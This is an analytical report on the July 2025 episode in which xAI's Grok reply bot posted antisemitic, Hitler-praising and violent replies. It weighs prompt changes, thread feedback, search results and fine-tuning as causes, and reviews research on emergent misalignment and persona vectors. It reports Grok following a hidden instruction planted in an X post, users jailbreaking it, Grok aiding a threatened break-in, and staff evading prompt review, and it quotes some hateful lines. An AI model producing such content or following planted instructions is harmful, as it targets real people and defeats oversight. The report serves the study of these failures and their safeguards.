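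When several users asked what Grok had meant by the remark about the surname, it said that people with names like Steinberg "keep popping up in extreme leftist activism". Andrew Torba, the founder of Gab, a social network popular with extremists, wrote that "incredible things are happening". A user commenting on his post asked Grok to pick the person from 20th-century history who could best "deal with this problem". Grok chose Hitler, who it said would "spot the pattern" and act on it, "every damn time". When a user asked why Hitler would be effective, Grok described rounding people up and sending them to camps.

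Each step follows from how the bot builds its context. The thread, *t*, includes the hostile post and the abuse under it. The model reads these with an instruction to reflect the tone, and writes a reply in the same tone. That reply becomes part of the thread, so the model reads it too the next time someone tags the bot there.

A crude calculation shows why this can escalate. Suppose hostility could be measured, and each reply is *m* times as hostile as the post it answers. After *n* rounds, hostility has changed by a factor of *m*ⁿ. A courteous assistant has an *m* well below 1, so an insult fades within a reply or two. An instruction to reflect the tone moves *m* toward 1, where hostility persists but does not grow. Telling the model to be engaging and unafraid to offend could push *m* above 1. At 1.2, five rounds multiply the hostility by about 2.5. Users who enjoy the spectacle add to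 the hostility each time they post.

Part of the effect requires no instruction. A language model continues a text as similar texts have continued, and people who write one antisemitic post often write another. If the thread already contains such a post under Grok's name, the model is more likely to produce another. The phrase "every damn time" appears in the reply about the surname and again in the reply about Hitler, which was under a different post. Evidently, users had brought in material from the first exchange, or the bot's searches had retrieved it.

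The loop also helps explain why correcting Grok didn't stop the attacks. CBS News reported that several users told Grok it had misidentified the woman. Grok admitted the mistake more than once, then went back to attacking the fictional Steinberg and making antisemitic comments, sometimes in the same conversation. A correction adds one accurate post to the thread, but the hostile posts remain and the instruction to match them still applies.

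### How far the replies were unprompted

As the replies spread, an account called AF Post wrote that Grok was praising Hitler and blaming Jews for "anti-White hate" "unprompted", in a post that PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) reproduces. The replies were not literally unprompted, because Grok answers only when someone tags it, but users did not always introduce the hateful idea. Sometimes Grok did, sometimes a user's question already pointed to the answer, and sometimes users worked to get Grok to write something vile.

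The remark about Steinberg's surname is the clearest example of hateful content that nobody had asked for. The user wanted to know who was in a picture. Other people in the thread had probably supplied the idea, but Grok didn't have to repeat it. So AF Post was right that the attack on Jews was unprompted, but wrong about the mention of Hitler, which came in answer to a question that invited it.

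The weekend thread about films began with a viral post saying that films become hard to enjoy "once you know". A user asked Grok, "Once I know what?" Grok answered by complaining about ideological bias and "anti-white stereotypes" in Hollywood, which the user had not mentioned. It mentioned Jews only after someone asked whether "a particular group" was injecting these themes, a recognisable allusion to the conspiracy theory about Jews in Hollywood.

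The published accounts of some replies omit what the user wrote. JNS reports that Grok answered a photo of eight Jewish men, among them the commentator Ben Shapiro and the congressman Jerry Nadler, with antisemitic rhymes and stereotypes. The case would be quite different if the user had asked for a rhyme about the men than if the user had asked for their names.

The same gap affects the replies about foreign politicians. The Polish government said it would report xAI to the European Commission over Grok's remarks about Prime Minister Donald Tusk, and a Turkish court blocked some of Grok's content over comments about President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and religious values. Musk Watch reports both reactions but quotes neither the replies nor the requests that prompted them. The trouble was not confined to English because two of the revived instructions told Grok to answer in the language of the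 post. One of these also told it to match the post's tone.

Most of the famous replies answered leading questions. The user who asked about a 20th-century figure assumed there was a "problem" for such a figure to deal with, which in that thread meant Jews, but did not name Hitler. In another exchange, the user asked how Hitler would handle America's current troubles. Grok's answer, quoted in SiliconANGLE (2025), praised his supposed remedies for immigration, Hollywood and the economy and used an old code phrase for Jews, although the question could be answered without praising him. A leading question makes a hateful answer more likely but does not guarantee one, and most chatbots at the time would have objected to the premise.

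Grok picked the name "MechaHitler" when a user made it choose between that and an equally silly name built on the word "Jew". thezvi concluded that describing Grok as "proclaiming itself MechaHitler" was only a slight exaggeration, because the trick was weak and Grok could have picked the other name. Grok went on to use the name for itself in further posts, and later called this "pure satire".

Other users had to push Grok to get such replies, or at least made clear what they wanted. The Ringer (2025) describes a user who wanted a "Heil Hitler" for the hedgehogs and got one. According to NPR, neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into recommending a second Holocaust. Replies like these show weak safeguards, but they are less useful as evidence of what an ordinary user would have seen that day.

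Users also got Grok to write violent rape fantasies about Will Stancil, a lawyer and political commentator. He posted that he would be glad to help any lawyer who wanted to sue X and find out why Grok was "suddenly publishing violent rape fantasies about members of the public". The Dispatch apparently describes the same episode without naming him. It reports that Grok advised users on how to break into a lawyer's house and assault him, and that it used his activity on the app to work out when he was likely to be asleep. The users' requests excuse very little, because Stancil had no part in them and Grok posted the material in public, where anyone who wished him harm could read it.

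Nate Persily, a professor at Stanford Law School, told the Washington Post's *X ordered its Grok chatbot to ‘tell like it is.’* (2025) that the bigger question was whether the rants came from mass prodding by users or from instructions that were flawed all along. If xAI's account is right, both contributed. An instruction to match the thread gives anyone who posts in it more influence over Grok's reply, so a provocation that would have failed on an ordinary day could succeed on 8 July. Musk's phrase "too compliant" describes Grok's response to such provocation reasonably well, but it doesn't fit the remark about the surname, where Grok added something the user had not requested.

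As in May, some users asked Grok to explain its replies. Stancil wrote that Grok had explicitly said Musk changed it so that it could "call out patterns in Ashkenazi surnames". Neither the published lines nor the eleven that xAI listed contain anything like this. Grok probably generated the explanation from what people in the thread were already saying.

### How many replies there were

xAI gave no count of the hateful replies in its apology, and no outside count for 8 July seems to exist. At the rate researchers measured that autumn, about 13,000 replies an hour, the bot would have posted some 210,000 replies while the update was active. News reports quote a few dozen at most. A thousand hateful replies would be far more than anyone has documented and would still be less than half of one percent of the total.

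The closest thing to a measured rate comes from Migliarini and colleagues, who ran an automatic toxicity classifier over the Grok replies in their collection. It flagged 366 of them, or 0.09%, and the researchers found that toxic replies were "rarely unprompted". The figure usefully describes the bot over many months but is a poor guide to a single day. xAI deleted many of the worst posts, so any download made afterwards would have missed them. The classifier mostly caught obscene language or casual abuse, and may well have missed a calmly worded remark about Jewish surnames.

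People therefore know about the replies mainly from screenshots, which are a very unrepresentative sample. The median Grok reply in the study by Bobek and colleagues got 44 views and no likes, replies or reposts. People rarely share screenshots of ordinary replies, but a reply that praises Hitler can reach millions. Users can also try as often as they like and share only the outrageous results. If a type of request produces an outrageous reply once in a thousand times, the probability of getting at least one in 2,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰, or about 86%.

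A screenshot may also leave out part of the request. thezvi warned that messages to Grok could contain invisible instructions, so a reply that looks spontaneous might have been prompted by text the reader can't see. He thought the circulating examples were obviously cherry-picked and to some degree engineered, but still extremely bad.

Selective prompting and sharing can't explain the change. People had been baiting Grok for months, and its worst answers had always spread furthest, but praise of Hitler became widespread only on 8 July and stopped when xAI switched the bot off. More people were baiting Grok that day, and xAI gave "increased abusive usage" as its reason for the shutdown, but many of them came because of the Steinberg replies, and Grok had made the remark about the surname before most of them arrived.

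### The comparison with Tay

Many people were reminded of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016 and shut down after 16 hours, almost exactly as long as xAI's update was active. By then Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them praising Hitler or denying the Holocaust. Both companies exposed their bots to strangers who enjoyed corrupting them, and let what those strangers wrote shape the bots' answers. But many of Tay's worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function that let users dictate the words, whereas Grok composed its own and sometimes went beyond what anyone had asked for. People also had more reason to rely on Grok, which had been checking facts on X for four months, than on Tay, which was a new experiment. Microsoft blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people". Musk at first gave much the same explanation, and xAI took another three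 days to say that the bot had been following the company's own instructions.

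## Whether a prompt change alone can explain the July replies

xAI's explanation of 12 July makes two claims. One is that the revived instructions set off the hateful replies, and the evidence for that is fairly good. The other is that the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". This doesn't follow from the first claim, because the same instructions could do far more damage with one model than with another.

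Musk's own remarks support both answers. PC Gamer quotes him blaming "a system prompt regression" that let people manipulate Grok. But Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) describes an exchange on the weekend of the apology, in which a user complained that the latest Grok accepted human-caused climate change. Musk replied that when he tried to make Grok less of a "woke libtard cuck", it flipped too easily to "mechahitler". According to 80,000 Hours' *MechaHitler*, a video reconstruction of the incident, he had spent several hours trying to solve this with the system prompt before giving up. He blamed the text the model had learned from. A prompt may still cause a fault that changing the prompt can't fix, but a model that flips from one extreme to the other after small edits has a problem in its weights.

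People who tried to explain the July replies proposed four main causes, which can also combine. They predict different things:

| Explanation | Other chatbots given the same lines | The private app on 8 July | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The revived instructions alone | Similar hateful replies | Normal, because it never received the lines | Starts and stops with the update |
| The instructions acting on a model with weak safety training | Ruder replies, little hatred | Normal, because it never received the lines | Starts and stops with the update |
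| Recent fine-tuning | Nothing unusual | Abnormal, if it ran the same new weights | Starts when the new weights go live and outlasts the update |
| Search results and posts treated as trustworthy | Depends on what they retrieve | Abnormal wherever it retrieved the same posts | Grows as hateful posts pile up |

Only a test of the same instructions on other chatbots would show whether the instructions alone were enough to produce the July replies or whether the model also had to be weakly trained. Nobody seems to have published such a test.

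### The objection that other chatbots would not do this

Ian Bicking, a programmer, thought it "very credulous" to blame a prompt update. In a comment that Willison added to his post of 10 July, Bicking wrote that "Other models can't be pushed into racism, Nazism, and ideating rape" by a small change to a system prompt. If the prompt did unlock this behaviour, he wrote, then xAI had a much looser approach to safety than its competitors. Zvi Mowshowitz was "very confident" that the line about politically incorrect claims would not have caused anything like this in ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini.

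Others doubted the prompt explanation because Grok had changed so much. Read wrote in *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?* that a prompt edit is "generally not sufficient" for such a total change of personality, and he suspected a combination of a bad prompt and new training data. Solomon Messing, a New York University professor who used to work at Twitter, told Engadget in *How exactly did Grok go full 'MechaHitler?'* that a shift in training was the more likely cause. He said that if one system prompt was all that kept Grok from Nazi rhetoric, that was like attaching a plane's wings with duct tape. In *Mecha-Hitler, Grok, and why it's so hard*, Goedecke thought the most likely cause was reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce more of the kind they prefer.

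These critics wrote before xAI published its list of revived instructions, so they were judging the wrong lines. Goedecke guessed that the prompt contained something like an order to seek the truth even at the risk of sounding like Mecha-Hitler, but it did not. Their objection still holds, because none of the lines xAI blamed mentions Jews or Hitler, and an instruction to be engaging and match the tone of a post looks about as harmless as the line thezvi had in mind.

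The May incident makes the July replies harder to explain by a prompt change alone. In May, Grok mostly hedged even though someone had explicitly told it to accept a racist conspiracy theory, whereas in July it recommended Hitler without being told to hate anyone. The two edits may have worked differently, with the May instruction telling the model to state a conclusion it had learned to reject and the July lines describing a kind of speaker. Alternatively, the model may have changed between the two incidents.

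The instructions may also predate July. xAI called the code that held them deprecated, which suggests that the bot had used them before. The reply bot arrived on X in March 2025, xAI began publishing its prompts in May, and Willison could not find the "politically correct" line in the published history, so the instructions may have been in use that spring. There is no record of a wave of replies praising Hitler from those weeks. If the same instructions were harmless then, something else was different in July, whether the model's weights, its searches or the users writing to it. But xAI hasn't said when it last used the instructions, or whether all eleven were ever in use at the same time.

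xAI did not answer these critics by name. The nearest thing to an answer is the ablation experiment that singled out the three lines. In the notation used earlier, that experiment varies *s* and holds *w* fixed. It can show that this model needed those lines to misbehave. It can't show that another model would have misbehaved with them.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the revived lines multiply the odds of a hateful answer to a baiting question by 1,000. The result then depends on the model's starting odds, which come mostly from training. A model that starts at odds of 1 to 10 million ends at 1 to 10,000, and hardly anyone notices. A model that starts at 1 to 10,000 ends at 1 to 10, a probability of about 9%. Removing the lines eliminates about 99.9% of the hateful answers in both models, so the test looks equally convincing for both, though only the second has produced a scandal.

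A little evidence suggests that Grok's safeguards were already weak before the prompt change. Tangermann, in *Elon Boasts of Grok’s Incredible Cognitive Power*, cites a report by the technology news site The Information, which quoted a person who had worked closely with Grok models. This person thought that the underlying model probably had no Nazi tendencies, but that the version on X lacked basic controls that companies usually add after the first stage of training. This is one anonymous opinion, reported second-hand, but it fits Grok's conduct on the day, when the model seems to have had some learned restraint and lost it under mild pressure. 80,000 Hours describes Grok praising Hitler when baited and then, asked to follow up, calling him a genocidal monster. Grok also refused at first to join in the abuse of Will Stancil, but gave way when users reframed the request as hypothetical.

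Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that the toxic replies didn't surprise him, because companies initially train these models on unfiltered online text. ChatGPT and Claude were initially trained that way too, so the training explains how Grok could write such replies, but not why it did when the others didn't.

### Timing and the private app

The best evidence for xAI's account comes from Poland. The update went live at 11 p.m. on Monday in California, which was 8 a.m. on Tuesday in Warsaw. According to 80,000 Hours, Polish users quickly noticed a change. On Monday, Grok had answered their political question neutrally and resisted provocation. On Tuesday morning, it joined in an obscene attack on the politician Roman Giertych. The Steinberg posts began at about 8 a.m. Pacific time, roughly nine hours after the update, so neither that thread nor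 the crowd it drew can have caused the Polish replies. A documentary maker picked these examples, and a few replies are weak evidence of how common such replies were. But a sudden change within hours of the update is what we would expect if the revived lines caused it.

The weekend's replies are harder to explain. Grok's answer about Jewish executives in Hollywood predates the update, so the revived lines can't have caused it. Wyatt Walls, a hobbyist tester of language models quoted by thezvi, suspected the prompt edit of 6 July, which had removed the cautions about X posts and search results. He also thought that Musk's posts hinted at fine-tuning. Either the edit or fine-tuning could have made Grok more prone to such replies before Monday night, as could an unpublished edit. The revived lines would then have strengthened an existing tendency.

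xAI had a motive to fine-tune Grok and possibly the material to do it. Musk had asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to train on, though xAI may never have used them. CBS News cites a Business Insider investigation that found documents in which xAI told the people who rate Grok's answers to look for "woke ideology" and "cancel culture". In the same documents, xAI told them that Grok shouldn't impose an opinion that confirms or denies a user's bias, so it was hardly asking them to make Grok bigoted.

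Walls suspected that the bot was running Grok 4 before its official release. Read reproduces the main clue, a reply about Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and sex offender, in which Grok answered in the first person as if it were Musk. Grok 4 turned out to have a tendency to consult Musk's opinions, which fits Walls's suspicion. 80,000 Hours calls the evidence for a quiet launch "decent". But PolitiFact dates the replacement of Grok 3 to 9 July, and Goedecke suggested that the Epstein reply might have come from a prompt telling Grok to respond as Musk would. No such line is in the published prompts or in xAI's list. If Walls was right, both *w* and *s* changed that weekend, and a test that only removed lines from the prompt would not have revealed the change in *w*.

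Users of the private app reported nothing wrong that Tuesday. This counts against explanations that rely only on weights shared by the app and the bot. It also counts against a general failure of search, since the app searches the web and X too. It fits xAI's explanation, which depends on instructions given only to the bot. But it doesn't rule out that xAI used different weights for the bot, and experiments on fine-tuned models have since given another reason for caution.

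### What training on bad examples does

The experiments concern emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues first reported in February 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main models, on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for help with code and the answer contains an undisclosed security hole. They then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of questions, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none of the original model's. It recommended that AI enslave humans, praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice. The effect disappeared when the researchers changed the examples so that the user asked for insecure code for a security class. The model had apparently learned something about what sort of character writes insecure code for an unsuspecting person.

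Later work reproduced the effect with other training data. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes fine-tuning Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7%, and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2. According to the review in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026), other researchers got the same result with bad medical advice and extreme sports recommendations, in models of the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. A single "rank-1 adapter", about the smallest addition that one can train onto a model, was sometimes enough. Read had cited the expense of retraining as a reason to doubt the fine-tuning explanation, but these results suggest that a damaging change could have been cheap.

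Several commentators quickly applied the finding to Grok. Cooper (2025), after speaking to several experts, argued that companies train chatbots to be kind, truthful and unprejudiced, so training one to be "anti-woke" activates the opposite of all these traits together. Goedecke gave a similar account, in which a model that moves a little to the right in "personality space" ends up at "MechaHitler". He doubted that this held a moral lesson, since texts can place two things together for many reasons. Both accounts go beyond the experiments. Betley and colleagues trained models on covertly harmful code, and the follow-ups used harmful advice, both of which are very different from conservative opinions. The experiments therefore don't show whether a model trained to argue for lower taxes would also learn to praise Hitler.

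*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that narrow fine-tuning damaged a model's answers to a broad range of questions, but not to all of them or to the same degree. The model's internal activity while reading a question, recorded before the fine-tuning, partly predicted how badly it would answer that question afterwards. The same training may therefore do different damage to different starting models.

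*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines remedies for the broad misbehaviour that can follow training on bad data, such as further training on harmless data. The treated models passed ordinary tests, but the misbehaviour returned when researchers added cues from the original training context. If xAI had fine-tuned Grok on quarrelsome threads from X and then given it ordinary assistant training, the same weights might behave well in a private chat and badly in a public thread, which is full of such cues. Nothing indicates that xAI did this, but the possibility means that good behaviour in the private app doesn't rule out the weights as a cause of the July replies.

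### What a prompt can do to an unchanged model

All those experiments change the weights, *w*. If xAI is right that the weights played no part in July, the experiments' percentages can't be used to estimate how often Grok should have gone wrong. The research into how the effect works is more useful, because part of it applies to a model that hasn't been retrained.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) studied GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate patterns that people can try to interpret. The pattern that most strongly steered the original model towards misalignment responded, in the training text, to quotations from morally dubious characters. The paper calls it the "toxic persona". It also became active when GPT-4o was given certain jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. Jailbreaks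 that tried to redefine who the assistant is activated it most strongly. So a prompt can activate the pattern without any change to the model's weights.

A year later, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér et al., 2026) looked for such patterns in four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Harmful fine-tuning strengthened patterns related to jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Amplifying single patterns in well-behaved models, without retraining them, produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The researchers then searched a million web documents for the likely origin of the patterns and found recurring stories about villains and domination. The name "MechaHitler" fits this theme, since it belongs to a video-game villain.

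The "persona vectors" method, from Anthropic and its collaborators, makes the link to system prompts plainer. Runjin Chen and colleagues (2025) asked two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the same questions under two sorts of system prompt. One sort called for a trait, such as evil or flattery, and the other called for its absence. The persona vector is the difference between the average internal activity *a* in the two groups of answers:

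*v* = mean(*a* with the trait) − mean(*a* without it).

Adding a multiple of *v* to the model's activity while it writes strengthens the trait, and subtracting one weakens it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also recommends using the vectors for monitoring. Chen and colleagues measured the model's activity just before it began an answer, under system prompts that encouraged the trait to varying degrees. The activity's position along *v* correlated with how strongly the trait appeared in the finished answer, with coefficients of about 0.75 to 0.83. The researchers also found that when fine-tuning brought out a trait, it moved models along the same direction.

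Emergent misalignment can also occur without training or access to the model's internals. Nikita Afonin and colleagues (2025) put examples of bad answers on a narrow topic into the context and then asked about something else. With 64 examples, three leading models gave broadly misaligned answers between 2% and 17% of the time. With 256 examples, the rate reached 58%. When the researchers had the models reason step by step, the reasoning in about two-thirds of the misaligned answers justified them by adopting a reckless or dangerous persona.

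This is the closest laboratory match to the Steinberg thread, where the context filled up with hostile posts and the bot's own earlier replies. It also shows that Bicking overstated his case, since prompting can make other companies' models behave badly. But 64 examples that researchers chose for that purpose are a much stronger influence than three lines about tone and the dozen or so posts in a thread. People also write persona jailbreaks specifically to break a model. A mild prompt could work in the same way but still be far too weak to make a well-trained model praise Hitler.

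Grok seems to copy a speaker's manner very readily. Migliarini and colleagues reproduce an exchange in which a user asked why a dead animal's feet twitched in boiling water, then swore at the bot and used a slur. Grok gave a sensible explanation of the heat's effect on muscle in language nearly as foul, but did not return the slur. Only its manner changed in that thread, whereas on 8 July its values changed too. The laboratory results suggest one possible mechanism, in which a model that adopts the voice of the people around it may also adopt the beliefs such people usually hold.

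### Search results and Grok 4's first week

Text from strangers can steer Grok even when nothing is wrong with xAI's instructions. In February 2025 Fabian Stelzer, who works on an AI product called Glif, posted a hidden instruction on X next to a nonsense keyword, "FriedGangliaPartyTrap". Willison recounted that when a question included the keyword, Grok 3 found the post and followed it, answering with a haiku in praise of Glif. Anyone could have planted a more harmful instruction in the same way. On 8 July the posts that Grok retrieved were full of its own most quoted remarks. 80,000 Hours suggests that this reinforced the Hitler persona, though nobody outside xAI knows how the searches worked.

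Grok 4, released on 9 July, showed this more clearly within days, when it searched for its own surname and found the "MechaHitler" meme. This no longer required the old instructions, because people had written about what the bot did on 8 July and the new model treated their accounts as a description of itself. Goedecke had given a similar warning, that a model which searches for posts about Grok would "get told that it's a Nazi" and might act accordingly.

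The other fault was that Grok 4 consulted Musk's views when asked for its opinion on contested subjects. Jeremy Howard, a data scientist, asked it which side it supported in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict and told it to answer in one word. Gizmodo reported that it consulted 29 of Musk's posts and 35 web pages before answering "Israel". Willison's *Grok* (2025) reports the same behaviour at his first attempt. The displayed reasoning included statements that the model had no personal opinions and that Musk's stance "could provide context, given his influence". AFP's *Latest Grok chatbot turns to Musk for some answers* (2025) confirmed the behaviour with a question about colonising Mars, but it did not occur with a question about the best type of mango.

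Willison doubted that there was a secret instruction, as many people suspected, because Grok 4 readily printed its system prompt and its search instructions, and neither mentioned Musk. He guessed that the model searched for Musk's views when asked for its opinion because it could identify xAI as its maker and Musk as xAI's owner. Two details support this explanation. In another user's run of the same question, the model searched for Grok's own past statements instead and answered "Palestine". The search for Musk's views also depended on the word "you". When Willison changed "Who do you support" to "Who should one support", the model exceeded the one-word limit, ran five searches and drew up a table of arguments on each side.

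So both faults arise in the same way. When a question assumes that Grok has a name or an opinion that training never settled, the model searches for one and adopts whatever it finds. It took its opinions from its owner's posts and its surname from a joke about its predecessor's "MechaHitler" replies.

xAI's fix came in steps. On 13 July it added a comment to the prompt which said that following Musk's views was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025). By 15 July the prompt told Grok to form its answers independently of the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI". As Willison (2025) recorded, a second edit told it not to trust outside sources about its own identity and to avoid searching for them. xAI later added the words "even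 when asked".

In that case, xAI used a prompt to suppress a fault that it traced to the model, so a prompt edit can stop a behaviour that the prompt didn't cause. The July replies ended on 8 July because xAI switched the bot off. They didn't return under a cleaned-up prompt, which shows that the prompt could control them, but not that the weights were sound.

When Willison published Grok 4's prompt on 11 July, it still contained the line that he and others had first suspected, which told the model not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Grok 4 had some embarrassing failures that week, but it did not start recommending Hitler to people across X. This suggests that the line was not enough to cause the July replies on its own, as thezvi had said, though the comparison is loose because Grok 4 was a different model in a different product.

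### What would settle the question

The revived instructions most likely triggered the replies because the model's safety training was too weak to prevent them, and threads and searches then made the replies worse. The replies changed abruptly on Tuesday morning while the private app kept working normally, which suggests that the instructions were the trigger. The instructions were mild, users could quickly bait the model, and its successor also had faults, which suggests that the safety training was weak. Fine-tuning in late June or early July may also have contributed, and the weekend's replies must have had a cause other than the revived instructions. xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model" is the least well supported part of its account.

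xAI could settle most of this from its own records. It would have to say which weights the reply bot ran on 8 July, whether the app ran the same ones, and what training they had received since the spring. It would have to publish the complete context behind some of the worst replies, including the search results. It would also have to supply the numbers missing from its ablations. The most informative experiment would be to give the same threads and the same eleven lines to the bot's earlier weights. If those turned hateful just as often, recent fine-tuning would drop out as a cause. xAI did publish a safety report on Grok 4 that August, with results from outside evaluators, but it concerned the new model.

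Outsiders can run the comparison with other companies' models without xAI's help. The instructions are public, screenshots preserve much of the Steinberg thread, and anyone can still download open-weight models of the period such as Llama 3.3. If one of them gave no hateful answer in 3,000 runs, its true rate would very probably be below 0.1%. Bicking and thezvi would then have been right that the prompt lines could not make a rival's model answer this way. If it recommended Hitler as readily as Grok did, xAI would have a much better case than the one it published.

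## How prompt changes reached the public bot: review, testing and rollback

In February 2025, three months before the "white genocide" replies, users found a line in Grok 3's system prompt telling the model to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". The reply bot had not yet arrived on X, so the line affected the private chatbot. VentureBeat's *xAI's new Grok 3 model criticized for blocking sources* describes screenshots of the instruction, which Wyatt Walls, a tester, had posted. Walls also got Grok 3 to bypass the instruction briefly and write a profane rant to both men about their posts.

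xAI blamed one employee, but its co-founder Igor Babuschkin gave two accounts of how the line got in, and they don't fit together well. One was that the employee had pushed the change without asking anyone for confirmation. The other, which eWeek reports, was that code reviewers had missed it. If nobody had to approve the change, xAI let a single person rewrite the instructions of its main product. If reviewers did look, they passed a line that named the company's owner. Both could be true in a loose sense, for instance if the employee put the line into a larger update that a colleague skimmed.

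Babuschkin said that xAI removed the line as soon as users pointed it out, and that Musk was not involved. Because users could read the prompt and object, he concluded that "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). However, *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (The Decoder, 2025) notes that the prompt also instructed Grok never to display it. Babuschkin called this a precaution against Grok accidentally including its instructions in answers.

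Before a company releases a change to a live chatbot to everyone, it normally approves and tests the change, tries it on a small share of users, and has staff monitor the results so that it can roll the change back if they are bad. In February the approval step failed, and users rather than staff caught the problem.

### Approval

xAI said that it had a review process for prompt changes in May and that whoever inserted the South Africa instruction "circumvented" it. The company said it had investigated thoroughly but never explained how the person got around the review. They might have edited the live file directly, approved their own change, or used a shortcut meant for emergencies. Each would need a different fix, so outsiders can't judge whether xAI made the right one.

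Engadget lists what xAI promised in response:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, so that the public could comment on every change.
- It would add checks to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to watch, 24 hours a day, for bad answers that its automated systems had missed.

The July update went out less than eight weeks later. xAI never called it unauthorised, and never said who had reviewed it or what they had looked at.

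| | What changed | Who approved it | How people noticed | How long it ran |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | One line in the private chatbot's prompt | Nobody, or reviewers who missed the line | Users read the prompt | Unknown; probably days, as Grok 3 was about a week old |
| May 2025 | A passage in the reply bot's prompt | Nobody, by xAI's account | Users got answers about South Africa to unrelated questions | Several hours at least; xAI gave no end time |
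| July 2025 | Software that put eleven old instructions back into the reply bot's context | xAI has not said | Users posted the replies; xAI says its staff also saw bad ones | 16 hours |

### An insider evading review, and an approved change that nobody tested enough

A control that stops one of these two faults may do nothing about the other, even though they look much alike from outside. In both cases, the bot writes something appalling and the company publicly blames a change.

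Permissions are the main defence against an insider who evades review. Servers can be set to load a prompt only if a second person has approved that exact text, and to record who changed what in a log that the person making the change cannot edit. These controls work without anyone judging whether an instruction is wise, and they would have stopped the May edit, assuming the insider had no accomplice and could not bypass the servers.

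Permissions would probably have made no difference in July. A second engineer reviewing that update would probably not have seen the eleven instructions, which were elsewhere in old code. Even an engineer who saw them might have approved them, since an instruction to match the tone of a post looks harmless. Somebody had to run the changed system on realistic threads and read the output to find the problem.

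A fairly simple check would have helped in both cases. Just before sending the context to the model, the software can compare the company's instructions with the last approved copy and raise an alarm if they differ. In May the check would have found an extra passage about South Africa, and in July eleven extra lines. xAI's prompts are templates whose text varies with the settings, so the software would need a record of every permitted version. The check also would not show whether an approved prompt is any good.

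### When the owner gives the order

Permissions and tests both depend on someone inside the company being able to refuse a change. An engineer can realistically refuse a colleague's edit, but is much less able to refuse the company's owner, who can dismiss them. If the owner orders an edit, a reviewer signs it and the log records it, the change is authorised under the company's own rules. It could still be operator-level tampering, meaning a change from inside the operator that steers a model's answers without proper approval or disclosure. Users reading the answers would not know about the order.

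There is no public evidence that Musk ordered the February or May edit. But he openly set the direction of Grok's politics in June and July, and xAI published the new lines about "politically incorrect" claims, so xAI's leadership presumably approved those edits. Their approval does not show that the edits were tested, and it may even discourage testing, because a tester who finds a problem has to report it to the person who wanted the change.

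An owner may influence the prompt without giving an order. According to Babuschkin, the employee who added the February line "saw the negative posts on X and thought it would help". Staff who see the owner complain about his chatbot in public can guess what he would like, and so can the colleagues who review their work, which makes review weakest on the subjects he cares about most.

The remaining controls have to lie outside Musk's chain of command. A company can publish each change when it takes effect, let outside auditors compare the live prompt with the published one, or give independent directors the power to protect a reviewer who refuses to approve a change. Of xAI's three promises, only publishing the prompts could constrain Musk himself, and only if the published text is complete. In July, the published text left out the revived instructions.

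### Testing

Suppose that a new prompt makes one reply in 200 objectionable. (The figure is invented.) If engineers collect *n* replies before release, the probability that at least one is objectionable is

1 − (1 − 1/200)ⁿ.

If a prompt made 0.5% of replies objectionable, a trial of 100 replies would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one. That chance rises to 95% at roughly 600 replies and about 99% at 1,000. On the live bot, at 13,000 replies an hour, the same prompt would produce 65 objectionable replies an hour, or about 1,000 in the time that the July update ran.

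The calculation assumes that reviewers recognise every bad reply they read. If they overlook half of them, a trial of 1,000 still catches at least one about 92% of the time. The calculation also attributes every bad reply to the new prompt, although the bot produced some without it. Migliarini and colleagues' classifier flagged 0.09% of the replies in their collection as toxic, which would be about one in a trial of 1,000. Engineers therefore need to run the same threads with the old prompt and compare the two counts.

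A more serious problem is that test threads may not resemble real ones. If a prompt does harm only in abusive threads like those of July, engineers who test it on polite questions about films and football could review a million replies without finding a fault. They would need a collection of the most abusive threads the bot has replied to, and X has many of these. xAI could have run its ablation experiments before the update instead of after the shutdown, if anyone had known that the update would revive those lines.

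Almost any test would have exposed the problem with the May edit. Even if only half of all replies had mentioned South Africa, the chance that none of ten test replies did would have been less than one in a thousand. Either nobody read ten test replies, or someone did and found them acceptable.

Testing is unlikely to catch rare faults. If a prompt goes wrong once in 10,000 replies, a test of 1,000 replies will miss the fault about 90% of the time, yet the live bot would produce around 31 such replies a day. A company depends on the stages after testing to deal with these faults.

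### Gradual rollout

If xAI had sent the July update to 1% of the threads in which users tagged the bot, the updated version would have written about 130 replies an hour. Over 16 hours, it would have written about 2,100 replies under the revived instructions, instead of about 210,000. That would still have been enough to reveal a fault that affected one reply in 200, and the old version would have handled the other 99% of threads.

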